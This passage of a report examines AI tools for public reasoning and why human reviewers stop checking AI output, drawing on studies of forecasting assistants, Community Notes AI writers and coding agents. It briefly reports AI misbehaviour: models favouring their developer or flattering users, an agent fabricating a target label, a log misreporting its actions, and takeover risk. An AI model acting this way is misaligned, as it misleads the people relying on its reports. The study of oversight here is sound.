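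This design needs two control groups to rule out a false sense of understanding. People may do better the second time because they have thought about the question for longer, so one group should predict twice without an explanation. The other should read an explanation that sounds as convincing as the real one but contains no information about the model. If both explanations raise confidence but only the real one improves predictions, the improvement comes from what the explanation contains.

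The questions should include cases where the model is wrong and cases where the explanation is wrong, because an aid that only builds trust will look useful whenever both are right. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites evidence that people generalize from an explanation of one decision to the whole model, so some questions should test where the explanation stops applying. In Gemma's case, someone who understands the explanation should expect the error to return if the inputs are called "upper" and "lower", and to become rare if they are called "multiplier" and "offset". Running the model on both versions would show whether they were right.

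## AI tools for public and group reasoning

An auditor who finds that a model deceives its users usually can't take it off the market. The company's board decides whether to keep selling it, officials decide which tests to require, and voters choose the politicians who give those officials their powers. Few of these people will examine a model's activations or judge a debate between two AIs. They learn about AI mostly from news reports, company statements, experts and chatbots. If they can't tell which of these sources to believe, they may not act on a specialist's correct judgment.

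"AI for epistemics" refers to AI tools built to help people and groups find out what is true. Most of these tools deal with public claims of all kinds, including claims about AI.

### The case for AI for epistemics

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by the research organization Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Hardly anyone in power wants AI systems to seize control, so a takeover would most likely happen because powerful people had underestimated the danger. Finnveden's estimate of the probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This assumes that people who see the danger can also act on it, but a company might see it and still press ahead because it expects a competitor to do the same.

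Finnveden argues in *Project ideas* against leaving the hard questions about AI policy to future AI systems. Those systems will be better at answering them, but nobody knows whether AI will be able to analyze the problems before it can cause them. Starting early also has a political advantage, because people may welcome a new method of finding the truth while they expect it to support their views, and oppose it once they learn that it doesn't.

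Finnveden particularly wants AI companies and governments to use such tools, because these institutions will have the most advanced models first and make many of the important decisions. The tools should also make AI better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones, because an AI that is equally good at both doesn't help people tell which claims are true.

### How the same technology could make reasoning worse

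Forethought published an article in 2026 on how AI could improve or damage people's understanding of the world. AI can check sources and carry knowledge from one field to another with far less effort than people need. But it also lets anyone produce plausible errors, fake evidence and propaganda tailored to each reader. Some damage may be unintentional. For example, a company that uses its profits as a training signal may bias what its model tells people without meaning to. People across society may also lose the ability to think critically if they hand more and more of their thinking to AI.

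Forethought expects these effects to reinforce themselves. People who reason well are better at recognizing which tools will help them reason, while people whose information is already distorted may choose tools that distort it further. Today's AI-written text also becomes training data for later models. In the past, improving or degrading public reasoning took sustained human effort, which limited how far either could go. AI removes much of that limit and may change the situation faster than people and institutions can adapt.

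The evidence for this is mostly historical analogy, such as the Scientific Revolution on one side and cults that cut members off from skeptical relatives on the other. The article also doesn't settle whose reasoning matters most. If good outcomes depend on everyone's understanding, the tools have to reach the general public, but if they depend on a few decision-makers, a briefing tool for government ministers might achieve more than a widely used browser extension.

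### Tracing a claim to its origin

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) explain how several such tools might work. One of them, provenance tracing, starts from a document and shows where its claims came from:

1. An AI system breaks the document into separate claims.
2. It follows each claim's citations back to the original evidence.
3. It scores every source on the way, looking for conflicts of interest and for sources that only cite each other.
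4. The reader sees a short summary and can open the full chain.

Suppose a news article reports that an AI system detects 95% of cancers, but the article relied on a press release based on a test of 40 scans that the manufacturer had picked. A board member deciding whether to buy the system could learn this in seconds.

The AI has to read every source in a chain correctly, so longer chains are more likely to contain a mistake. If it reads each source correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets a chain of five right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Scoring sources is harder than finding them, because people disagree about which ones deserve trust. Forethought would treat an AI answer without traceable sources as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to make answers easier to trace.

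### Tracking a source's record

In a reliability tracker, an AI system samples dated statements from everything a politician, commentator or company has said in public and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It then compares the claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what the person or company did. It rates each kind of statement and might add a warning that someone is reliable on one topic and overpromises on another. An official could use a tracker to see how often an AI company had kept its promises about safety testing.

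Vague statements are hard to score, so Forethought suggests averaging over their plausible meanings. People could also game the ratings by predicting only what is obvious or by deleting predictions that failed. To discourage this, a tracker could record who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. The operator might still face lawsuits from people with poor ratings. Even an accurate rating describes only past statements, so a source could build a good record on small matters and then mislead people on a large one.

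### Testing AI systems for bias and flattery

Forethought also proposes public tests of AI systems' honesty and fairness. In a "flip test", the tester asks an AI system the same question twice, changing one detail. The tester might describe a safety failure at an AI company and ask how serious it was, naming the system's own developer in one version and a competitor in the other. If the system is consistently more lenient towards its developer, it is biased. A flip test for flattery changes what the user appears to believe. Journalists could publish the scores, and developers could train their models to score better.

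A flip test detects only differences in treatment, so a system that was too lenient towards every AI company would pass. Developers might also train a model to do well on the known tests without making it more honest elsewhere, so Forethought recommends changing the tests from time to time.

Finnveden suggests instead testing people after they have talked to an AI about a topic. Researchers would ask them related questions and check whether they answered better or worse than people who hadn't talked to it. This could catch an AI that says only true things but misleads people by choosing which ones to mention. It also comes closer than the other tests to measuring the AI's effect on people's unaided judgment.

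### Assisting forecasts

Decisions about AI depend on forecasts, such as how soon a system will be able to do a given job. A person asks a forecasting assistant a question, and the assistant looks for similar past events, adjusts for what is different this time and suggests an estimate with a range of uncertainty. The person can argue with the assistant before settling on a forecast. Researchers can measure the forecast's accuracy directly, because the event eventually happens or doesn't.

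*AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave 991 people recruited online an AI assistant and asked them six questions about the following month, including how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea. One group used a version of GPT-4 instructed to follow the habits of exceptionally accurate forecasters. A second group used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. The comparison group used a much weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

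The careful assistant reduced people's average error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. The table gives errors on each question in standard deviations of the comparison group's errors on that question.

| Average error (lower is better) | Weak assistant | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
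| Bitcoin question | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| The other five questions | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–ruble question alone | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The Bitcoin question distorted the comparison. It asked for the computing speed of the whole Bitcoin network, a number in the hundreds of millions, and some people seem to have entered the price of a bitcoin instead. The typical answer in the overconfident assistant's group was about 100,000 times as high as in the other groups, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so the careful assistant's advantage needs to be confirmed.

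Surprisingly, the overconfident assistant helped even though its own forecasts were poor. When the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated the number of sea arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the careful assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder about the question. A simpler explanation is that many participants didn't know the right order of magnitude, and even a biased assistant could often supply it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the comparison group's model was both weaker and barred from forecasting.

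Either way, better forecasts don't prove that the assistant is well made. The overconfident version helped its users overall, but they would have had no warning about the ruble question, where they did worse than the comparison group. A government department that tested a forecasting tool only by whether staff improved on average could approve a badly biased one.

All the forecasts came from a single session, and nobody tested the participants without an assistant afterwards, so the study measured only assisted judgment. It also had no group that worked entirely without AI.

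### Adding context to posts

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest real-world use of such a tool. Volunteers write short notes with sources on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Since September 2025, X has also let AI accounts propose notes, but people still rate them.

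Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the most productive of these accounts, the Community Writer, which their own team runs. It works in five steps:

1. It collects posts that users have questioned or asked for a note on.
2. One model predicts which posts are likely to receive a note that raters find helpful.
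3. Two versions of X's Grok model research the post and draft notes.
4. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, or whose sources don't match the pictures in the post.
5. Once people start rating a note, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail.

In June 2026, this one system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes X displayed as helpful. The number of helpful notes per day, written by people and AI combined, rose 86% in the year after AI accounts joined.

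These figures measure approval and reach, not accuracy. The developers trained one Grok version on what raters had previously found helpful, and the other models filter out notes that raters are unlikely to approve. If raters tend to like a kind of plausible mistake, the system will learn to make it, as chatbots trained on human approval can. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but the study appeared in 2024, before AI accounts could write notes.

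Li and Bakker (2026) also measured approval in an independent test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same set of posts. They analyzed 108,169 ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones.

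Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better across the political spectrum, but the advantage was very uneven. In a version of their analysis that sorts raters into three groups, the advantage was about as large among left-leaning raters as among neutral ones, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The difference was also small when the same person rated both kinds of note on one post. Raters scored the two notes equally in 71% of those comparisons, and rated the AI's note higher in 54% of the rest.

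Raters could tag a note as incorrect, which was the closest this study came to measuring accuracy. They used the tag about equally often for AI notes and human ones (24.0% and 22.6% of the less favorable ratings). They were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7% for human notes), often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. The AI notes cited more reputable sources, but a note can still misstate what a reputable source says.

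Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a post received a note. Readers therefore acted on the notes, but the drop doesn't show whether notes make people better judges. To find a lasting effect, researchers would have to test whether regular readers of notes recognize misleading posts that don't have one.

### AI mediation of group discussion

Boards, committees and citizens' assemblies have to reach decisions together. Google DeepMind built an AI mediator to help groups do this, the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member writes an opinion on a question. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that one model drafts possible group statements and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members then criticize the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

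The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in 2023. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), participants rated the AI's statements higher than those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. A modest majority, about 56%, chose the AI's statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided after the discussion. The first statements represented majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but the revised ones gave minorities extra weight.

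The study measured approval and agreement but not accuracy, and many political questions have no established correct answer. But groups that oversee AI often disagree about facts, such as whether a system is safe enough to release. A mediator designed to produce a statement everyone can endorse might produce one that avoids the disputed fact or is false. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a related objection from Volpe (2025), who argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reach their own conclusions.

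AI mediation makes the mediator faster, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This would allow more people to be represented, but they would no longer practice hearing and answering objections.

### When everyone uses the same tool

A group can be more accurate than its members because their individual mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity, and their independent errors have a standard deviation of 20. The error of their average has a standard deviation of 2 (20/√100). If they all consult a tool that pushes their estimates up by 10, the average will be about 10 too high, however many people take part. A tool that reduces people's independent errors but adds a shared one could therefore improve most people's judgment and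 still make the group's worse.

The forecasting experiment contains some evidence of this. Schoenegger and colleagues used medians to score each group's forecasts as a whole. Without the Bitcoin question, the error was 0.15 with the weak assistant, 0.11 with the careful one and 0.28 with the overconfident one. So the overconfident assistant nearly doubled the group's error compared with the weak one, although it had reduced the average individual's error. With the Bitcoin question included, the overconfident assistant's group had the lowest error, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion. It is also unclear whether they used the median forecast or the median error. Only the median forecast would show how well a group's mistakes cancel out.

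A few AI accounts now write much of the context that Community Notes adds to posts on X. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and that the notes' topics and languages reflected how the accounts' operators had set them up. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of the product, replied that people clearly value these notes. Human raters can still reject a mistaken note if they notice the mistake, but they can't make up for missing notes by rating the existing ones.

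Human writers still contribute a good deal. Miller and colleagues found that 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal. Another 42% had notes only from AI, which the researchers interpret as a sign that volunteers were satisfied with those notes. Volunteers may also have stopped competing with a system that usually proposes a note first. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a process that X has offered since February 2026 and that keeps people more involved. Grok drafts a note, and volunteers improve it through ratings and written suggestions.

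Sharing a tool doesn't always lead to shared mistakes. The medical trainees who used the same AI to read lung scans had fewer mistakes in common than those who worked without it. The risk of shared mistakes is greatest when the tool makes errors its users can't detect.

A group can reduce the danger by collecting people's judgments before they see the tool's. In an experiment reported in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), showing two AI models the median human forecast made their forecasts 17% to 28% more accurate, but averaging the human and AI forecasts was more accurate still. A board could average forecasts this way by having each member write down a probability before anyone opens the AI's report.

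### Who builds, pays for and trusts these tools

In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and developers $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks working on such tools. It produced a set of pilot projects. Several continued afterward, some with the foundation's support, according to a reply to readers in Forethought's newsletter. This suggests that someone found them worth pursuing, which is much easier to achieve than a measured improvement in people's judgment.

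Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that such tools will become easier to build, and that getting people to adopt them will then be the harder problem. In 2024, the main obstacle was the quality of the AI models. By 2026, many useful tools were possible, but few people had done the work to develop them. As AI takes over more of that work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly. People will still need time to decide which tools to trust, and they may have many more to choose from.

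Most readers are unlikely to pay for an AI tool that marks misleading rhetoric in everything they read. Forethought calculated the cost, assuming 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page and five AI calls of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per sentence. One hour of reading would use 3 million tokens, which at 2025 prices would cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds. A note on a single post would cost about 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it, so it makes more sense for a platform or publisher to pay once for all its readers. Investment firms trade on what companies say, so they might also pay for ratings of those statements.

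Community Notes spread in roughly this way. Readers on X see the notes without installing or choosing anything, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems. But X also depends on volunteers' time. The Community Writer's filters and deletions are partly meant to save that time, and its notes received only 22% of all ratings.

AI companies and governments have the most computing power for such tools, but they also have a stake in the tools' assessments of them. Forethought suggests that smaller organizations with better incentives could test the tools that larger ones build, which would cost less than building their own.

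People have good reason to trust a forecasting tool once it has a long public record of being right. A tool that rules on misinformation is harder to check, because its users often consult it when they don't know the answer. Forethought worries about "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre or biased tool becomes popular early and keeps its position by recommending itself over better ones. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can inspect. X publishes its notes, ratings and scoring algorithm, which let both Indicator and Li and Bakker study the AI writers.

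Some people may reject a tool no matter how open it is. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which certain groups were much less willing to take part in a discussion if AI was involved. Finnveden proposes that institutions with different political loyalties each verify the same AI system, so that most people can hear the result from an institution they already trust. This would work only if the institutions reached similar conclusions. If each approved only the tools that favored its own side, people would have more reason to trust their side's tools without having a better way to find out which tools were right.

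## Attention and incentives: why people stop checking

In most of the experiments described so far, people's only job was to judge an answer. Reviewers at work usually have other things to do. Checking takes time now, while a missed error may cause trouble months later or in another department, or may never come to light. So someone who can catch an error may not look for it.

### What a check costs the reviewer

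Suppose an AI system's output contains an error with probability p, and a careful check would find it with probability d. Let L be what a missed error costs the reviewer, and c what the check costs. Checking is worth the reviewer's while if

p × d × L > c.

L includes only the reviewer's own losses, such as time spent on repairs or a damaged reputation, not harm to customers or colleagues. It is smaller if nobody traces errors back to the reviewer.

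In this invented example, a check takes 10 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and the reviewer loses two hours to each missed error. If p is the chance that the AI's output contains an error, a check saves the reviewer p × 0.8 × 120 = 96p minutes on average. That is more than the 10 minutes spent checking only when p is above about 10.4%.

| AI's error rate | Average time a check saves | Reviewer's choice | Errors that get through per 100 outputs |
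|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.2 minutes | Check | 4 |
| 12% | 11.5 minutes | Check | 2.4 |
| 8% | 7.7 minutes | Don't check | 8 |
| 2% | 1.9 minutes | Don't check | 2 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 12% to 8%, the reviewer stops checking and more than three times as many errors get through. The employer would want the reviewer to keep checking at much lower error rates. If each missed error loses the company 50 hours of work, a 10-minute check saves more time than it takes, on average, whenever the error rate is above about 0.4%.

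Deskilling makes the problem worse by reducing the reviewer's reason to check as well as their ability. If lack of practice cuts the share of errors they can find from 80% to 40%, checking is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time.

People at work don't know p exactly, so they estimate it from experience. An AI that errs on 5% of its outputs has a 36% chance of producing 20 good ones in a row (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), which could persuade a reviewer that it hardly ever fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another knew that they were skipping checks and called it a problem of discipline. A third said that when they were very busy they might not even notice. The inequality describes a decision, so it explains the third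 person's behavior less well than that of the other two.

### Tests that pass whether or not the code is right

Dissanayake and colleagues then gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills six short tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct on two tasks. On two others, it contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. On the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained why. Participants couldn't move on until the code passed the checks, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

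Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). Their confidence that the code met every requirement was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 tasks in which they hadn't. An employer couldn't have used these ratings to decide whose work to check again.

Few of them had simply accepted the code. On 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required checks.

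| What participants did about a silent defect | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Looked beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. On 23 tasks their extra checking was generic, usually rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.

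One task shows why this achieved so little. The program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. The supplied example could still come out right, so rerunning it didn't show that the program worked. Even a sensible test of cancelled charges would have missed the defect. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, someone has to ask what could be wrong with this particular program. In the inequality, a generic check has a low c but a d close to zero, and the person who runs it may still feel they have checked.

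Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although they presumably spent some of the extra time on repairs. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The agent's first attempt was also wrong on two-thirds of the tasks, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be at work. But little depended on the code, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

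### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers did much of their oversight before there was any output to review. They set limits on the agent and worked out a plan with it, then watched it work and reviewed the result. Setting limits can take little attention, because an agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete it, even if nobody reads its code carefully.

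Reviewing the finished code was harder, and some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the result as efficient rather than perfect oversight. These developers were experienced and worked at well-resourced companies, so others may find reviewing even harder.

According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), agents also wear people down by repeatedly asking for permission to continue. Users stop paying attention to what they are approving, which researchers call approval fatigue. Each request takes little effort to read, but a person who reads 50 harmless ones has made that effort 50 times without catching a problem. If developers train later models on what users accepted, careless approvals could teach those models to repeat the mistakes users missed.

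Careful work can also look like poor performance. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a large technology company had half an hour to build a model with an AI agent that would predict which employees would leave. The dataset had no record of who had left, and participants were told this in the instructions. Unless participants intervened, the agent invented such a record from the other data, then predicted it from the same data. The resulting accuracy of around 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who managed to train a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

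Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how their model worked. The seven who understood their own work best had completed 30% of the required output on average, compared with 76% for the eleven who understood it least. Ma and colleagues call this loss of output the "diligence tax". A manager who rewarded finished work would have tended to reward those who understood their work least. Two designers handed in everything the task required but could answer none of the questions, while one data scientist answered all of them but had completed an eighth of the work.

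Experts were not always careful. They understood more than novices on average, but three experts scored zero, and those who understood little had left most of the work to the agent.

The study's time limit created some of this trade-off, since real job applicants had several days for the same task. The researchers also left out questions about steps a participant hadn't reached, so people who built less had less to explain. The size of the difference is very uncertain because the group was so small.

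### Changing the price of help and the reward for being right

If people weigh benefits against drawbacks, changing either should change what they do. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for requesting help. They had 124 people put six objects in order using logical clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost points for each request, 0.1 in one group and 0.18 in another.

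People who paid the lower price asked for help 6.67 times on average, compared with 3.33 for the higher price. Individuals varied so much that this twofold difference was statistically significant only by a lenient standard (a one-sided p-value below 0.10). About 40% of those who could ask for help never did.

After help was removed, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those who had received expensive help and 92 for those who had never had help. Improvement was linked to how long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help, not to how often they asked. Participants chose how long to work before asking, so the link may not be causal. The help was always right, so the experiment measured how readily people rely on help instead of thinking for themselves, but not whether they check the help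 they get.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paid people to be careful when the advice was bad. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, using six questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the last of five experiments, half of the 853 participants automatically saw the AI's answer. Some participants in each half earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

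| What participants had | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, no payment | 35% | 27% |
| No advice, payment | 39% | 27% |
| Wrong advice, no payment | 1% | 7% |
| Wrong advice, payment | 7% | 14% |

Payment doubled the accuracy of people who saw the bad advice, so some of them could do better when it mattered to them. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without advice, even though declining every question would have avoided any loss. By these averages, they lost about 6.5 cents per question (14% right and 79% wrong), while paid participants without advice lost less than one cent.

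The likely reason is that the advice changed what people believed. Under these rules, answering makes sense for anyone more than 50% sure. In an earlier experiment in the series, paid participants who could ask the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for those who couldn't. Someone who really has a 73.5% chance of being right should expect to gain 4.7 cents by answering. Payment raises L, the cost of a mistake, but has little effect on someone who believes p is low.

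The researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, which made it an unusual adviser. They point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is mostly right. The payments were also very small.

A third approach is to lower c by making checks quicker. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser and lists every step it takes. Users found the lists long and tiresome. One user trusted a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, although the basket contained two. The researchers then designed a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully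 better. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old display. Participants seem to have used the new display to save time, though 12 people are too few to rule out a real gain in accuracy.

### Why employers let skill decline

An employer gains from delegation straight away. The skill that staff lose may matter only years later, and perhaps to a different employer. *The Augmentation Trap*, by Caosun and Aral (2026), expresses this conflict as a model, which *The Capability Transfer* restates and extends. A worker with skill S who delegates a share u of the work to AI produces

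(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u.

The first part is what the worker does alone. In the second part, α is the tool's value to anyone, β is the extra value a skilled person gets from it, and γ makes each further bit of delegation less useful. Skill moves gradually towards (1 − u) times the worker's full potential, so someone who always delegates a quarter of their work ends up at three-quarters of their potential.

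The best amount of delegation depends on how far ahead the decision-maker looks. In one worked example, the best choice for a manager with a three-year horizon is to delegate 26% of the work, which leaves the worker at 75% of their potential. The best choice for a worker with a ten-year horizon is to delegate 14%, which leaves them at 86%.

*The Capability Transfer* adds a second generation of workers. Juniors do tasks that people can write instructions for, and seniors do tasks that depend on judgment. The AI gradually takes over more of both. The main assumption is that the judgment a tool supplies originally comes from people practicing without it, and that using the tool displaces this practice. Juniors become seniors only by working unaided on tasks the AI can't do.

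In the model's standard case, juniors delegate more than half of their work by 2035, and the company produces new seniors at 36% of the earlier rate. It runs short of seniors in 2032. The resulting loss grows from 1.5% of the company's work in 2035 to 9% in 2050, so a manager judged on this year's results would see only the savings.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The paper assumes many of the values that produce them, including the share of work AI could cover at the start and how fast that share grows. It also holds wages and demand for the company's work constant. The model implies that companies needed 17% to 31% fewer seniors by mid-2026, but payroll data showed senior employment flat or rising at that point. The paper attributes the gap to growing demand and to companies keeping staff they don't strictly need.

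### When a whole profession stops learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) applies similar reasoning to society. In the paper's model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A person who studies a problem gains both. The general part also adds a little to what everyone knows, but each contribution is too small for anyone to consider when deciding how hard to study. AI advice provides knowledge of the particular case, so people study less.

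Let X measure how precisely a community knows the general facts. From one period to the next,

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ².

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. If everyone stops learning, e is zero and uncertainty (1/X) grows by Σ² every period. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, so a decline in knowledge can reduce effort and lead to further decline. In the worst case, general knowledge (X) falls to zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. Accurate advice about a particular case is then useless, because people no longer have the general knowledge needed to apply it.

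Collapse requires people to cut their effort very sharply when its benefit falls. The model sets the cost of effort e at e^α/α, and collapse is possible only if α is below 1.25. At that value, effort near the point of collapse is proportional to the fourth power of its benefit, so halving the benefit cuts effort to a sixteenth. Below 1.25, the cut is even larger. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured how strongly people respond, although the result depends on it. Professional standards or curiosity might keep people learning anyway.

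The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already untrue in some fields. Acemoglu and colleagues mention its role in designing new proteins. In a version of the model where AI does contribute, general knowledge still declines but doesn't disappear.

There is suggestive evidence from one real community, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found that questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. *The Capability Transfer* reports that monthly questions fell from more than 200,000 at their peak in 2014 to about 1,400 in July 2026, though the decline began before chatbots. But programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats, so the knowledge may have moved out of public view without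 being lost.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that very accurate AI can leave people worse off in the long run, and that limiting its accuracy could help. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from their MIT research center, describes a temporary ban on such AI followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically unworkable. They would rather improve how people share knowledge they have verified, a change that raises welfare in every version of the basic model.

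People in the model know exactly how accurate the AI is and never have to check it. People who oversee AI also need general knowledge to notice its errors, so a decline in that knowledge could do more harm than it does in the model.

### What employers can do

An employer can plant errors in the AI's output and later tell reviewers which ones they missed. Reviewers can then expect to see more errors. In the invented example, the reviewer has no reason to check an AI that errs 2% of the time. If the reviewer loses two hours for missing a planted error, the same as for a real one, the employer would have to plant one in about every 12 outputs to make checking worthwhile. If the reviewer loses an eight-hour day, perhaps to retraining, one in 47 is enough.

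The programming experiment provides some indirect evidence on this. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had worked. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but chose better tests. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap, and an employer would want feedback to have that effect.

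Such suspicion may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so this is weak evidence that planted errors would have to be frequent. Planted errors would also have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, or reviewers would learn to find the wrong things, and someone would have to remove the planted errors before the work goes out.

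Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve the skill that makes checking useful. *The Capability Transfer* estimates that if juniors did a fifth of the work that the AI can't cover, and did it without help, a company would produce new seniors at 59% of the earlier rate instead of 36%. Because the juniors' unaided work is of lower quality, the total loss in 2035 would be 4.1% of the company's work, compared with 1.5% without the practice. By 2050 the loss would be 4.7% with the practice and 9.1% without it. A company would therefore have to accept worse results for years before it gained anything. The Polish colonoscopy study also suggested that practice may not work without correction.

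Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers also rotate staff so that nobody reviews for too long, and train them to recognize their own fatigue. Paying for time set aside for review goes further, because the employer then bears the cost of a check and the reviewer loses nothing by doing it. Results from Ma and colleagues suggest this could matter, since their participants had to choose between understanding the work and finishing it.

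More time won't by itself make a generic check useful, however. An employer could ask reviewers to write down what might be wrong with a particular output and which test would reveal it. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could help by listing the requirements that no test has covered. There is no evidence yet that either idea works, and people can fill in a form as thoughtlessly as they approve a request.

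L. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which people who were held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to follow wrong advice from an automated system. Their own results show the limit of this approach, because people who trusted the bad advice mostly gave wrong answers even when each one cost them money. Accountability probably works best when reviewers also find out how often the AI is wrong.

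Blaming reviewers for errors can also be unfair. A reviewer who has two minutes per output and no power to stop the system can't prevent most errors, and blaming them creates the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues warned about. To protect themselves, they might reject everything doubtful, including much that is right, or they might approve the work and hope it is correct. *The Capability Transfer* recommends giving juniors responsibility together with the work, so that they see the consequences of their decisions and learn from them.

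All four measures cost the employer money, and a company that loses little when its AI harms someone else has little reason to pay for careful review. Training required by law or a professional body is different, because the company can't save money by skipping it. The Stone Center summary gives professions with such mandatory training as an example of where AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it.

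## Whether human judgment can keep pace with the AI it judges

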